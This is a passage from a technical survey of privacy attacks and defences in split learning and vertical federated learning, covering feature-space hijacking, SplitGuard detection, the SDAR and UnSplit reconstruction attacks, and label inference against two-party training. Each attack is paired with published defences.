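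*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes and Mahloujifar, 2023) gives an upper limit on the success of any reconstruction attack against DP-SGD, and describes an attack whose results matched it. This work supports using less noise when reconstruction is the only concern. But it also found that training runs with the same epsilon and delta could differ significantly in how often reconstruction succeeded. Epsilon alone, even when it is large, therefore doesn't show whether reconstruction will succeed.

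*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) takes a more direct approach, using the settings of each training run and a sample of similar data to calculate the smallest error a reconstruction could have. A developer can also start from a target error and calculate how much noise to add. The method assumes DP-SGD with randomly selected records, so it doesn't directly apply to Gboard.

A large epsilon doesn't always prevent reconstruction, as the ARES attack on photographs showed at an epsilon of 10. Even where reconstruction fails, an attacker may be able to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone's messages mention a pregnancy. Because there are only two possible answers, a large epsilon allows near certainty, as it does for membership. Membership reveals little about a Gboard user, because so many people use the keyboard. For a patient in the Swedish hospitals' data,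 it would reveal a diagnosis of heart failure, so the hospitals couldn't justify a large epsilon by showing that reconstruction fails.

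## Split learning of images: a server that steers the client's layers and one that only watches

In split learning, the server receives separate activations for each image, so no image is hidden in a sum of updates. A malicious server can also use the gradient it returns to train the client's layers to produce activations that are easy to turn back into images. *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) introduced this attack, called feature-space hijacking.

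### How the server takes over the training

The server needs auxiliary images of the same general kind as the client's, such as faces if the client has photographs of faces. These images can be unlabelled and need not include any of the client's data. The server doesn't need to know the architecture or weights of the client's layers, or even the task they are meant to learn.

Write $f$ for the client's layers, $x$ for the client's images and $x'$ for the auxiliary images. The server trains three networks of its own:

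- an encoder $e$, which turns an image into activations of the same size as the client's;
- a decoder $r$, which turns those activations back into an image;
- a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that a set of activations came from the encoder and not from the client.

Each time the client sends a batch, the server takes a step to reduce three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{e,r} = \left\| r(e(x')) - x' \right\|^2$$

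$$\mathcal{L}_D = \log\big(1 - D(e(x'))\big) + \log D(f(x))$$

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \log\big(1 - D(f(x))\big)$$

The first loss trains the encoder and decoder together, so that the decoder can undo the encoder. The second trains the discriminator to give high scores to the encoder's activations and low scores to the client's. The third falls when the discriminator scores the client's activations as if they were the encoder's. For example, if their score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, $\mathcal{L}_f$ falls from about −0.1 to −2.3.

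Because the server can't adjust the client's layers directly, it computes the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_f$ with respect to each activation and returns that in place of the gradient of the real loss. The client backpropagates it as usual, and its layers gradually come to imitate the encoder. The server then runs the client's activations through the decoder to reconstruct the images, $\hat{x} = r(f(x))$.

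The discriminator compares whole collections of activations, not individual images. In principle, the client's layers could learn to give a handwritten 3 the activations that the encoder gives a 7, without the discriminator detecting the mismatch. In the experiments, though, the reconstructions closely matched the originals.

U-shaped split learning doesn't prevent the attack. The server can send made-up inputs to the client's last layers and ignore the gradient it gets back. SplitFed is also vulnerable, because the server still controls the gradients the clients receive.

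### What hijacking recovered

Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), characters from many alphabets (Omniglot) and celebrity faces (CelebA). Of the four cut positions they tried, the deepest gave the client a convolutional layer and four residual blocks, and even then the attack produced accurate copies from all four datasets. It took about 1,000 batches for digits and clothing, 2,000 for Omniglot and 3,000 for faces. A deeper cut slowed the attack but hardly changed the final error.

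In these tests, the auxiliary images came from the same dataset as the client's. The researchers then made them less suitable:

- **Different faces.** They attacked CelebA with UTKFace, a collection with a much wider range of ages and ethnic groups, and the error hardly changed. With the roles reversed, the attack even recovered pictures of infants, which CelebA doesn't contain.
- **A missing digit.** When they removed one digit from the auxiliary data, the attack still recovered the client's images of that digit with only slightly more error. Zero was harder than the others.
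- **Few classes.** They attacked photographs from 200 classes using auxiliary photographs from only ten. The copies had altered colours and missing details but still resembled the originals.
- **Skin lesions.** They attacked a varied collection of about 10,000 medical images using a separate, more uniform set of 900, and again recovered the client's images.

The skin-lesion test is the most relevant to hospitals because it suggests that a small public collection of images could be enough for an attack. But none of these tests used auxiliary images of a completely different kind, such as animal photographs to attack X-rays.

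The same method works for property inference if the server replaces the decoder with a classifier and has labels for the trait. The attack identified the gender of people in photographs with more than 90% accuracy and took fewer batches than full reconstruction. Pasquini and colleagues also adapted Hitaj and colleagues' 2017 generator attack for use by a malicious client in split learning.

### Catching a hijacker

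In a hijacking attack, the server stops training the client's layers for the agreed task. A federated client could notice this by testing the shared model, but a split-learning client doesn't have the server's layers, so it depends on the server for accuracy figures. The server can produce convincing figures by training a second, genuine classifier on the client's activations.

In *SplitGuard*, Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021) proposed a test that doesn't need the server's cooperation. The client occasionally sends a fake batch with random labels. If the server is training the agreed task, the wrong labels produce a larger gradient that points in a different direction. If the server is hijacking the training, the labels don't affect the gradient, because they don't appear in $\mathcal{L}_f$. The client discards the gradients from fake batches, so they don't harm its model.

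Let $F$ be the gradients from fake batches and $R$ those from regular ones, which the client also splits at random into $R_1$ and $R_2$. Write $\theta$ for the angle between two groups of gradients and $d$ for the difference in their average length. The client calculates

$$S = \frac{\theta(F,R)\, d(F,R) - \theta(R_1,R_2)\, d(R_1,R_2)}{d(F,R) + d(R_1,R_2) + \epsilon} ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. It then converts $S$ into a score between 0 and 1. In the experiments, the score was $1/(1+e^{-7S})$, and anything below 0.9 counted as suspicious.

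Suppose the fake gradients differ from the regular ones by 1.2 radians in angle and 3 in length, while the two regular groups differ from each other by 0.2 radians and 1. Then $S$ is 0.85 and the score is 0.997. If all the groups differ equally, $S$ is 0 and the score is 0.5.

Erdoğan and colleagues compared several detection rules, using 100 hijacked and 100 honest runs on each dataset. Every rule detected every attack during the first pass through the data, but the rules differed in how often they wrongly flagged an honest server. The fast rule uses a single early score, while the voting rule averages scores in groups of five and takes the majority result across the groups.

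| Data | False alarms, fast rule | False alarms, voting rule | Share of first pass before the voting rule caught the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0% | 55% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9% | 0% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 2% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 11% | 65% |

False alarms were more common on harder tasks because a model that classifies badly reacts less to wrong labels. When the fast rule stopped the attack, the attacker had recovered little more than noise. The voting rule takes longer, which gives the attacker more time. By the time it stopped the attack, the copies of digits and clothing were better, but those of CIFAR images still lacked the originals' distinguishing features.

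The test made each pass through CIFAR-10 about 22% slower and had no consistent effect on accuracy. It also caught a server that gave the hijacking loss and the real loss equal weight. A more careful server might try to recognise fake batches and treat them honestly. The client can make fake batches less obvious by randomising only some of the labels, but the scores then take slightly longer to settle.

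Later detectors include the Gradients Scrutinizer (2023), which also looks for signs of manipulation in the gradients. *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard outlier-detection method instead of hand-designed scores, and reports almost no false alarms provided the client has modest computing power.

### Noise and distance correlation

Clients could also try to make hijacking harder by adding noise to the gradients they receive, a form of differential privacy that Gawron and Stubbings tested. According to Erdoğan and colleagues, this only delayed the attack, which still produced accurate copies after more batches. They suggest combining noise with SplitGuard, because the delay gives the client more time to detect the attack.

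Another defence trains the client's layers to reveal less. Distance correlation measures how strongly two sets of numbers depend on each other, including in ways that aren't linear. Vepakomma and colleagues proposed adding it to the loss, so that the client's layers minimise

$$\alpha_1\, \mathrm{DCOR}(x, f(x)) + \alpha_2\, \ell ,$$

where $\ell$ is the task's loss and the two weights set the balance between privacy and accuracy. The client can calculate the first term itself.

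Against a hijacker, the second term is the attacker's loss. On MNIST, Pasquini and colleagues found that the defence worked only when $\alpha_1$ was so large that the network could hardly learn any task. Even then, the server could overcome it by multiplying its own loss by 25. They also showed that low distance correlation doesn't prove that activations are safe, by training a network on faces to produce activations that scored very low but that a decoder could still turn back into the originals.

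### Attacks that leave the training alone

An honest-but-curious server returns the correct gradients, so SplitGuard has nothing to detect. The server has neither the weights of the client's layers nor any way to run its own images through them, so it has to build a substitute for those layers.

Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), in *UnSplit*, did this without any auxiliary data. Their server knows only the architecture of the client's layers. It starts with a blank image $\tilde{x}$ and a copy of the layers with random weights $\tilde{\theta}$, and alternates between two searches:

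$$\tilde{x} \leftarrow \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \left\| f(\tilde{x}; \tilde{\theta}) - a \right\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(\tilde{x}), \qquad \tilde{\theta} \leftarrow \arg\min_{\tilde{\theta}} \left\| f(\tilde{x}; \tilde{\theta}) - a \right\|^2 .$$

Here $a$ stands for the activations the client sent, and TV is the same smoothness penalty as in gradient matching. The attack gives the server an approximate image and an approximate copy of the client's layers.

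Many combinations of image and weights can produce the same activations, and their number grows with the number of layers, which makes the attack harder. On MNIST, the mean squared error rose from 0.048 with one client layer to 0.098 with six. When the server joined its copy of the client's layers to its own layers, the resulting model classified 97% of test digits correctly with one client layer and 63% with six.

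Other passive attacks use auxiliary images to narrow down the possibilities. In PCAT (Gao and Zhang, 2023), the server trains a pseudo-client, a substitute for the client's layers, to work with its own layers. Because the server's layers were trained on the real client's activations, a substitute that works well with them should produce similar activations. The server then trains a decoder to turn the substitute's activations back into images. In FORA (2024), the server trains a substitute on public images so that its activations resemble the client's.

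Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, introduced SDAR, which starts from nearly the same idea as PCAT. They compared what the different attacks require:

| Attack | Changes the client's training | Auxiliary images | Labels for those images | Client's architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | Yes | Needed | Not needed | Helpful |
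| UnSplit | No | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| PCAT | No | Needed | Needed | Helpful |
| SDAR | No | Needed | Needed | Helpful |

SDAR and PCAT also can't use auxiliary images from classes outside the client's task. The operator must therefore know what the client is classifying, whereas a hijacker doesn't need to. A hospital's technology partner would usually know this and might be able to find labelled public scans.

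### How SDAR works

Zhu and colleagues first tried training a substitute $s$ and a decoder $r$ on auxiliary images. The decoder worked well on the substitute's activations but badly on the client's. The substitute had fitted the auxiliary images too closely, so it solved the same task as the client's layers but represented images differently.

They fixed this with two discriminators. $D_1$ tries to tell the client's activations from the substitute's, and $D_2$ tries to tell real auxiliary images from reconstructions of the client's images. If $g$ stands for the server's layers and $y'$ for the auxiliary labels, the substitute minimises

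$$\ell\big(g(s(x')), y'\big) - \lambda_1 \log D_1(s(x')) ,$$

and the decoder minimises

$$\left\| r(s(x')) - x' \right\|^2 - \lambda_2 \log D_2\big(r(f(x))\big) .$$

In each case, the second term falls when the discriminator classifies the fake as real. The server keeps $g$ fixed during these steps and updates it only as the protocol requires.

SDAR trains an invertible network to match the client's layers, whereas a hijacking server steers the client's layers towards a network that it can invert.

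The first discriminator, $D_1$, reduced SDAR's error much more than the second, $D_2$. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was 0.021 with both discriminators, 0.058 without $D_1$ and 0.023 without $D_2$.

The attack didn't need much auxiliary data. The error rose to 0.030 when the server had only one auxiliary image for every 20 of the client's. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.022 to 0.033 when ten of the 100 classes were missing. Not knowing the client's architecture also made little difference. But the auxiliary images always came from the same dataset as the client's, so these tests were easier for the attacker than Pasquini and colleagues' tests with different faces or skin lesions.

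SDAR also works against U-shaped split learning, where the server doesn't have the client's labels. The server also trains a substitute for the client's last layers, which lets it infer the labels. The image error remains below 0.025.

Zhu and colleagues compared SDAR with hijacking on CIFAR-10, giving both attacks the same auxiliary images. The images reconstructed by hijacking looked only slightly better. SDAR also left the client with a properly trained model, while the real task's loss fell much more slowly under hijacking. The detectors therefore stop hijacking, the more conspicuous attack, but leave most of the risk in place, at least when the server has suitable labelled images.

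### How much a deeper cut helps

A later cut should leave less of the image in the activations. Zhu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a network made up mainly of nine blocks. The table shows the mean squared error for each passive attack, including PCAT, which they implemented themselves.

| Blocks on the client | SDAR | PCAT | UnSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.067 |
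| 5 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.067 |
| 6 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.021 | 0.057 | 0.066 |

A plain grey square would have an error of roughly 0.06 on these images. UnSplit therefore recovered nothing useful at any of these depths, and PCAT recovered very little at seven blocks. SDAR's error also rose with depth, but its copies were still recognisable. At four blocks, its average error on images sent in batches of 128 corresponds to a PSNR of about 21 decibels, similar to what Geiping and colleagues got from the gradient of a single image.

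Moving the split deeper soon defeats the purpose of split learning, because with seven blocks the client already holds nearly half the network's weights. Zhu and colleagues tested splits as deep as nine blocks, which left the server with only 650 weights, and SDAR's error was still falling when training ended.

SDAR also recovered images more accurately when the client's layers were wider and so sent more numbers for each image. This helps explain why earlier passive attacks looked stronger in their original papers. Gao and Zhang, for example, tested PCAT on a much wider network with at most four convolutional layers on the client.

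### Making the activations carry less

Distance correlation made little difference to UnSplit, even though UnSplit's server doesn't interfere with the loss. On MNIST with three client layers, Erdoğan and colleagues measured an error of about 0.065 without the defence and 0.08 with it, and the copies were still clear.

The results against SDAR on CIFAR-100 were more mixed. Zhu and colleagues weighted distance correlation by $\alpha$ and the task's loss by $1-\alpha$, and trained SDAR's substitute with the same penalty.

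| $\alpha$ | SDAR's error | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.022 | 96.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.031 | 94.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.041 | 94.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.043 | 74.6% |

They reject the defence because images remained visible even at 0.8, where accuracy fell sharply. But a setting of 0.4 nearly doubled SDAR's error and lowered training accuracy by only two points, so the defence does weaken the attack, though it doesn't hide the images. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, did much less. At a rate of 80%, it cut training accuracy to 40% and raised SDAR's error only to 0.025.

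Zhu and colleagues also argue that differential privacy can't protect the activations themselves. The guarantee would require an image's activations to look almost the same whatever the image showed, so the server couldn't learn to classify from them. Adding less noise would preserve more accuracy but wouldn't provide a meaningful guarantee.

*LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) discards part of the information in the activations before they leave the client. All clients use the same random matrix $R$, whose columns are at right angles to each other and have length 1. For an image with $d$ activations, listed in the vector $z$, the client sends only the $k$ numbers in $R^{\top} z$. A typical choice reduces 4,096 activations to 512 numbers.

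For example, suppose there are two activations and $R$ is the single column (0.6, 0.8). The activations (5, 0) become 0.6 × 5 = 3, and (1, 3) become 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. The server can't determine which pair the client had, even though it has $R$. In the simpler version of LightSplit, the server multiplies this 3 by $R$ to get (1.8, 2.4) and feeds the result to its layers. In the other version, it trains a small network to convert the number into inputs for those layers.

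Random projections tend to preserve the distances between points, so images from different classes usually stay apart and the server can still learn to classify them. But the server can also use the projected activations to distinguish images within a class. LightSplit therefore has an optional penalty that pulls the activations of each class towards their average. Ideally, the server would then learn only what a typical member of the class looks like.

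### Which attacks LightSplit was tested on

Cihangiroglu and colleagues tested the simpler version against SDAR, FORA and UnSplit. The SDAR results are from CIFAR-10, with four blocks on the client and an eightfold reduction. Higher error, lower structural similarity (SSIM) and higher LPIPS indicate better protection.

| Defence | Mean squared error | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.008 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
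| Projection only | 0.016 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Projection, penalty of 0.01 | 0.026 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Projection, penalty of 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The projection clearly made the copies worse, and with the stronger penalty the images were no longer identifiable. Measured by pixel error, though, the projection alone gave less protection than Zhu and colleagues got by moving the cut to seven blocks with no defence.

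Against FORA, the projection raised LPIPS from 0.47 to 0.63, and the stronger penalty raised it to 0.65. Sending fewer numbers doesn't guarantee protection. With a trained compressor instead of a random projection, FORA's copies were closer to the originals than with no defence.

The UnSplit result is harder to interpret because the attack produced only black images, and its error was exactly the same for every compression level and penalty strength. That suggests the search failed completely. The attack's error on the digits or garments, ignoring the background, rose by 27% on MNIST and 9% on Fashion-MNIST, but we can learn little from these increases about what a better search could recover.

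The cost in accuracy depended mainly on the difficulty of the task:

| Data | No defence | Simple version, 8 times fewer numbers | Trained conversion, 8 times fewer | Simple version, 32 times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.6% | 91.1% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 98.6% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 83.5% | 83.4% | 82.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | 52.8% | 56.5% | 51.3% |

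Cihangiroglu and colleagues claim that LightSplit keeps more than 95% of the original accuracy with up to 32 times fewer numbers. On CIFAR-100, the simple version kept 89% with an eightfold reduction and 86% with a 32-fold one.

These figures also assume that all clients share the same first layers. When each client kept its own, the penalty reduced accuracy much more. On CIFAR-10, with the deeper of two cuts, the simple version lost 9% of its accuracy without the penalty, 33% with a penalty of 0.01 and nearly half with 0.1. Clients that share their layers avoid most of this loss, but anyone who obtains the shared weights can run auxiliary images through them without needing a substitute for them. LightSplit doesn't cover attacks that use shared weights.

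The defence also has no formal guarantee and doesn't address hijacking, which Cihangiroglu and colleagues leave to detectors. A hijacker could presumably train the client's layers to put the most revealing information into the numbers that remain after the projection. A client that doesn't trust the server to follow the protocol would therefore also need a test such as SplitGuard.

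## Two-party training: inferring the labels the other party holds

Suppose an online platform shows a company's advertisements and knows what each user watches, while the company knows which users later bought. To predict purchases, they train a split network in which the platform runs the first layers and the company runs the rest and holds the labels. The company sends back a gradient for each user. The platform, which supplies the inputs, is the curious party here and wants to know who bought.

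### Length and direction of the gradient

Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, showed that an honest-but-curious platform can often read the labels from these gradients. Let $y$ be 1 for a buyer and 0 for anyone else, $z$ the score that the advertiser's layers compute from the activations $a$, and $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ the predicted probability of a purchase. The platform receives

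$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a} = (p - y)\, \frac{\partial z}{\partial a} .$$

The first factor is the gap between the prediction and the label. If 1% of users buy and the model predicts 0.01 for everyone, the gap is 0.99 for buyers and 0.01 for the rest. The second factor doesn't depend on the label and has a similar length for buyers and non-buyers.

Suppose $\partial z / \partial a$ is (3, 4), which has length 5. For a buyer, the platform receives −0.99 × (3, 4) = (−2.97, −3.96), with length 4.95. For a non-buyer, it receives (0.03, 0.04), with length 0.05. The norm attack treats the users with the longest gradients as the buyers.

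The difference in length shrinks as the model improves, but some of it remains. People with no interest in a product almost never buy it, so the model can predict with confidence that they won't. Interested people buy only some of the time, so its predictions for those who do buy stay uncertain.

The direction attack uses the sign of $p - y$, which is always negative for buyers and positive for everyone else. If $\partial z / \partial a$ points in a similar direction for two users, as it did in Li and colleagues' tests, their gradients point in roughly the same direction when their labels match and in roughly opposite directions when they don't. The platform can therefore sort users into two groups, and the smaller group is probably the buyers.

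Li and colleagues measured both attacks by AUC, the probability that the attacker ranks a random buyer above a random non-buyer. Early in training on Criteo, a large set of advertising records, the norm attack scored above 0.9 and the direction attack scored 1. They gave the attacker one buyer's gradient in each batch for the direction attack, which is a small advantage if buyers are known to be rare. On skin images labelled for cancer, both attacks scored close to 1 throughout training.

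Both attacks need a yes-or-no label and a separate gradient for each user. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (2021) describes an attack that uses only gradients averaged over a batch, so hiding the separate gradients isn't a complete defence.

Labels leak even more directly in vertical systems where each party computes a score for every class and the label holder just adds the scores up, with no layers of its own. The gradient is then negative only for the correct class, which is the pattern *iDLG* exploits. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, used this pattern to recover every training label in six datasets. A mixture of noise and pruning cut the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 39% and hardly affected the model.

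### Marvell: noise shaped to hide the label

The advertiser can add noise to each gradient before returning it. Noise of equal strength in every direction protects the labels poorly, because buyers' and non-buyers' gradients differ mainly along the line between their averages. On the skin images, the direction attack still scored above 0.9 with heavy noise of this kind.

Li and colleagues' defence, Marvell, calculates the best noise for each batch. Let $P_1$ and $P_0$ be the distributions of the noisy gradients for buyers and non-buyers, $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_0$ the covariances of the noise added to each, $q$ the share of buyers and $\Delta g$ the difference between the two average gradients. Marvell solves

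$$\min_{\Sigma_1, \Sigma_0} \; \mathrm{KL}(P_1 \| P_0) + \mathrm{KL}(P_0 \| P_1) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q\, \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1) + (1-q)\, \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_0) \le s \|\Delta g\|^2 .$$

KL divergence measures how easily someone could tell two distributions apart, and $s$ sets how much noise the advertiser will accept. The solution puts extra noise along $\Delta g$ and can treat the two classes differently. If the two divergences add up to $\kappa$, with $\kappa$ below 4, no attacker who looks at a single gradient can get an AUC above

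$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{2} - \frac{\kappa}{8} .$$

For $\kappa = 0.04$, the limit is about 0.6. In practice, Marvell finds the noise by assuming that the original gradients are normally distributed, which is only approximately true.

With $s = 4$, both attacks on the skin images scored close to 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. For the same protection, Marvell also generally kept the model more accurate than equal noise did.

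However, the limit applies to one gradient at a time, and the platform receives a new gradient each time it uses a record. Training on the skin images took 1,000 passes. If an image's true gradient stayed the same, averaging 1,000 noisy copies would cut the noise to about a thirtieth. Gradients change as the model learns, so the attacker would gain less. Li and colleagues leave open how much an attacker could learn from old gradients.

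### Completing the other half of the model

Fu and colleagues' main attack ignores individual gradients and uses what the platform's own layers have learned. Those layers have spent the whole of training adapting to help predict purchases, so their activations tend to separate buyers from non-buyers. In model completion, the platform:

1. trains normally with the advertiser and keeps its own trained layers;
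2. adds new layers with random weights to replace the advertiser's;
3. trains the completed network on a few users whose labels it knows, and on its own provisional guesses for the others.

The platform can then label anyone whose viewing records it has, including people who weren't in the training data. Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could get the known labels by paying its own employees for them.

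In most experiments, the attacker held half of each record, such as the left half of every image. In the table, "active" means the attacker also tampers with its own training. For CIFAR-100, a guess counts as correct if the true class is among the top five. For breast tissue, the figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of cases found with the share of flagged cases that are correct.

| Data | Known labels | Training records, passive | Training records, active | New records, passive | New records, joint model |
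|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 of 50,000 | 80% | 85% | 63% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 of 50,000 | 63% | 67% | 43% | 75% |
| CINIC-10 (small photographs) | 40 of 180,000 | 72% | 78% | 54% | 74% |
| Yahoo Answers (text) | 100 of 50,000 | 63% | 64% | 64% | 72% |
| Criteo (advertising) | 100 of 80,000 | 68% | 69% | 68% | 71% |
| Breast tissue images | 70 of 69,181 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

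Most of the attacker's knowledge came from the joint training. With 40 known labels on CIFAR-10, the same method scored 17% when it started from untrained layers. With ten known labels, one per class, it scored 66% with the trained layers and 12% with untrained ones.

In the active version, the platform makes its layers learn faster, so that the advertiser's layers come to rely on them more than on other parties' data. Simply taking larger steps could make training unstable, so the attacker adjusts the step for each weight separately. If $v_{\text{last}}$ is the weight's previous step and $v$ is the step that an ordinary optimiser would now take, before multiplying by the learning rate, the attacker uses

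$$v_{\text{new}} = r\, v_{\text{last}}, \qquad r = 1 + \frac{v}{v_{\text{last}}} ,$$

and keeps $r$ within fixed limits. If $v$ equals the previous step, the new step is twice as long. If $v$ is half as long and points the other way, the new step is half the previous one. The advertiser would have little reason to suspect anything. On CIFAR-10, the joint model's accuracy fell by 1.4 points, and on breast tissue its score rose slightly.

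Tampering helped most when the attacker had few features. With an eighth of the Criteo features, the passive attack hardly worked, but the active one was right about 60% of the time. Splitting the features among more parties weakened the attack. On breast tissue data, the active attack scored over 0.7 with up to eight parties, but about 0.64 with ten. Adding two features that overlapped with other parties' data raised the score to 0.76.

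### Why noisy gradients don't stop this attack

Marvell's noise averages to zero so that the platform's layers can still learn. Over many steps, the random errors largely cancel, and the layers learn to separate buyers from non-buyers. An advertiser could add enough noise to prevent this, but the joint model would then gain little from the platform's data.

Fu and colleagues found this trade-off with four ways of altering the gradients. Rounding the gradients to a few fixed values cut the active attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to about 25%, but it also lowered the joint model's accuracy from 81% to about 60%. Combining noise with pruning to weaken the attack by the same amount lowered the model's accuracy to about 40%.

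Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Label Leakage and Protection from Forward Embedding in Vertical Federated Learning*, tested Marvell against an attack on the activations that needs no known labels. For each batch, the platform finds the direction $v$ in which the activations vary most. With $\mu$ as their average, it gives each user the score

$$s = \left| \langle a - \mu,\, v \rangle \right| .$$

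It then splits the users into two groups by score and labels the smaller group as buyers. On Criteo, this reached an AUC of about 0.78 with no defence and nearly 0.75 with Marvell at $s = 8$. That is twice the noise setting that had stopped the gradient attacks on skin images.

In these tests, the attack never did better than the joint model did on new records. An attacker can exceed that performance on the records used in training, although Sun and colleagues treat it as an upper limit. In Fu and colleagues' CINIC-10 test, the active attacker labelled 78% of the training records correctly, while the joint model labelled 74% of new records correctly.

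Sun and colleagues propose that the advertiser add a term to its loss that penalises distance correlation between the platform's activations and the labels. This makes the platform's layers less likely to separate buyers from non-buyers, leaving more of that separation to the advertiser's layers.

### Differential privacy for labels

Label differential privacy uses the same inequality as ordinary differential privacy, but the two datasets differ only in one person's label. Randomised response is the simplest way to achieve it. Before training, the advertiser keeps each yes-or-no label with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and flips it otherwise. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, about 62% of labels stay unchanged. A platform that reads a label perfectly from a gradient then learns only the randomised label.

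Li and colleagues argue that differential privacy doesn't suit split learning because the platform already knows whose records are in each batch. This objection holds for guarantees meant to hide who took part, but randomised response is meant to hide only the label. If the advertiser randomises each label once and reuses the result, the label's privacy guarantee covers all the gradients the advertiser sends.

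Even so, the platform may guess most labels correctly. Sun and colleagues' attack scored close to 0.75 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, prove that no $\varepsilon$ above zero can guarantee a limit on the attacker's accuracy. Suppose 1,000 users have the same viewing history and all of them bought. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the advertiser flips about 378 of their labels, but most remain "bought", so the model correctly predicts a purchase for all 1,000. In one of the paper's tests, a model trained on handwritten digits at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ correctly labelled 96% of its training images.

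The guarantee limits something else, the attacker's advantage over the best possible guess from the inputs alone:

$$\text{advantage} \le 1 - \frac{2}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}} .$$

This is 5 percentage points at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 24 at 0.5 and 46 at 1. On an advertising-click dataset, an attacker was right nearly 97% of the time but had no advantage at moderate values of $\varepsilon$. So few people click that always guessing "no" is usually right.

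This is a reasonable definition of privacy for an individual buyer, whose own label has little effect on what the platform can guess. It may not satisfy the advertiser, because the platform learns from the advertiser's customers as a group which viewing habits go with buying, which it might not have known before training. The advertiser may consider this a trade secret, but learning it isn't a leak under label differential privacy.

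### Do the labels have to match natural groups?

In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that model completion succeeds mostly because the labels in common tests match groups already visible in the inputs, such as pictures of the same digit. They tested this by changing the labels, for example by labelling handwritten digits as odd or even, and report that the attack's accuracy fell from 94% to 19%.

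Most of that fall comes from rescaling. Random guessing is right 50% of the time for odd or even but 10% of the time for ten digits, so the paper divided the odd-or-even accuracy by five. A perfect attack would therefore score 20%. Before rescaling, the accuracy was about 93%, almost the same as with ten digits.

They also offer a proof that later layers hold more information about the labels. The proof assumes that the labels depend on the inputs only through the network's layers, but whether a user makes a purchase, for example, doesn't depend on the network. A layer can make the information in its input about a new user's label easier to use, but it can't add to that information.

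The proposed defence, moving the cut earlier so that the platform runs fewer layers, has better support. Moving the cut three layers earlier reduced model completion's accuracy from 53% to 26% on CINIC-10 without harming the joint model. It helped less on house numbers, where accuracy fell from 84% to 65%, and hardly at all on handwritten digits. An earlier cut also exposes more of the platform's inputs while protecting the advertiser's labels.

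### No known labels, and labels that are numbers

An attacker with no known labels relies more on the records forming natural groups. In Jiang, Fu and colleagues' *LEA* (2026), the attacker sorts its records into as many clusters as there are classes, then tries different ways of assigning labels to the clusters, training a copy of its model for one round under each. It keeps the assignment whose gradient is closest in direction to the real one. Ten classes allow 3,628,800 assignments, but matching clusters two at a time reduces the number of trial models to 190.

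The attack was more than 90% accurate on breast-cancer and credit records and more than 80% accurate on handwritten digits. But if the label holder has its own layers, the attack requires their starting weights to be positive, and networks normally start with both positive and negative weights. The attack also fails if the clusters don't match the labels.

Other labels are numbers, such as how much each customer spent. *Label Inference Attack against Split Learning under Regression Setting* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adapts gradient matching to recover them. The attacker builds a substitute for the label holder's layers and starts with random guesses for the labels. It then adjusts the substitute and the guesses until the substitute returns the gradients the attacker received and predicts the guessed labels. The substitute must also fit a few labels the attacker already knows. *Defending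 Label Inference Attacks in Split Learning under Regression Setting* (2023) treats gradient matching as the main threat to numerical labels, because model completion alone would need many known labels.

Xie and colleagues report average errors of 3% to 5% on three datasets, but the results are uneven. The attack succeeded most clearly on California house prices, where, with 40 known labels out of 16,000, the average error was 0.11 on a scale from 0.15 to 5. On power-plant output, the average error was 26, or 5%, but all the labels lie between 420 and 496, so always guessing the middle value could have done as well. For Boston house prices, the reported error of 3.5% can't be right if the average error was 2.31, because no label exceeds 50, which puts the error at 4.6% or more.

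Adding noise to the gradients raised the attack's average error on the Boston data from 2.31 to 6.72. It also raised the joint model's error from 2.24 to 6.35, so the defence reduced the model's accuracy about as much as the attack's.

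## Split language models: reading text from activations and gradients

A language model learns by predicting the next token, so its training labels are the text itself, shifted by one place. For "Please call me tomorrow", the labels are "call", "me" and "tomorrow". A client that sent these labels to the server would reveal everything but the first word. For this reason, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* that the client must compute the loss itself.

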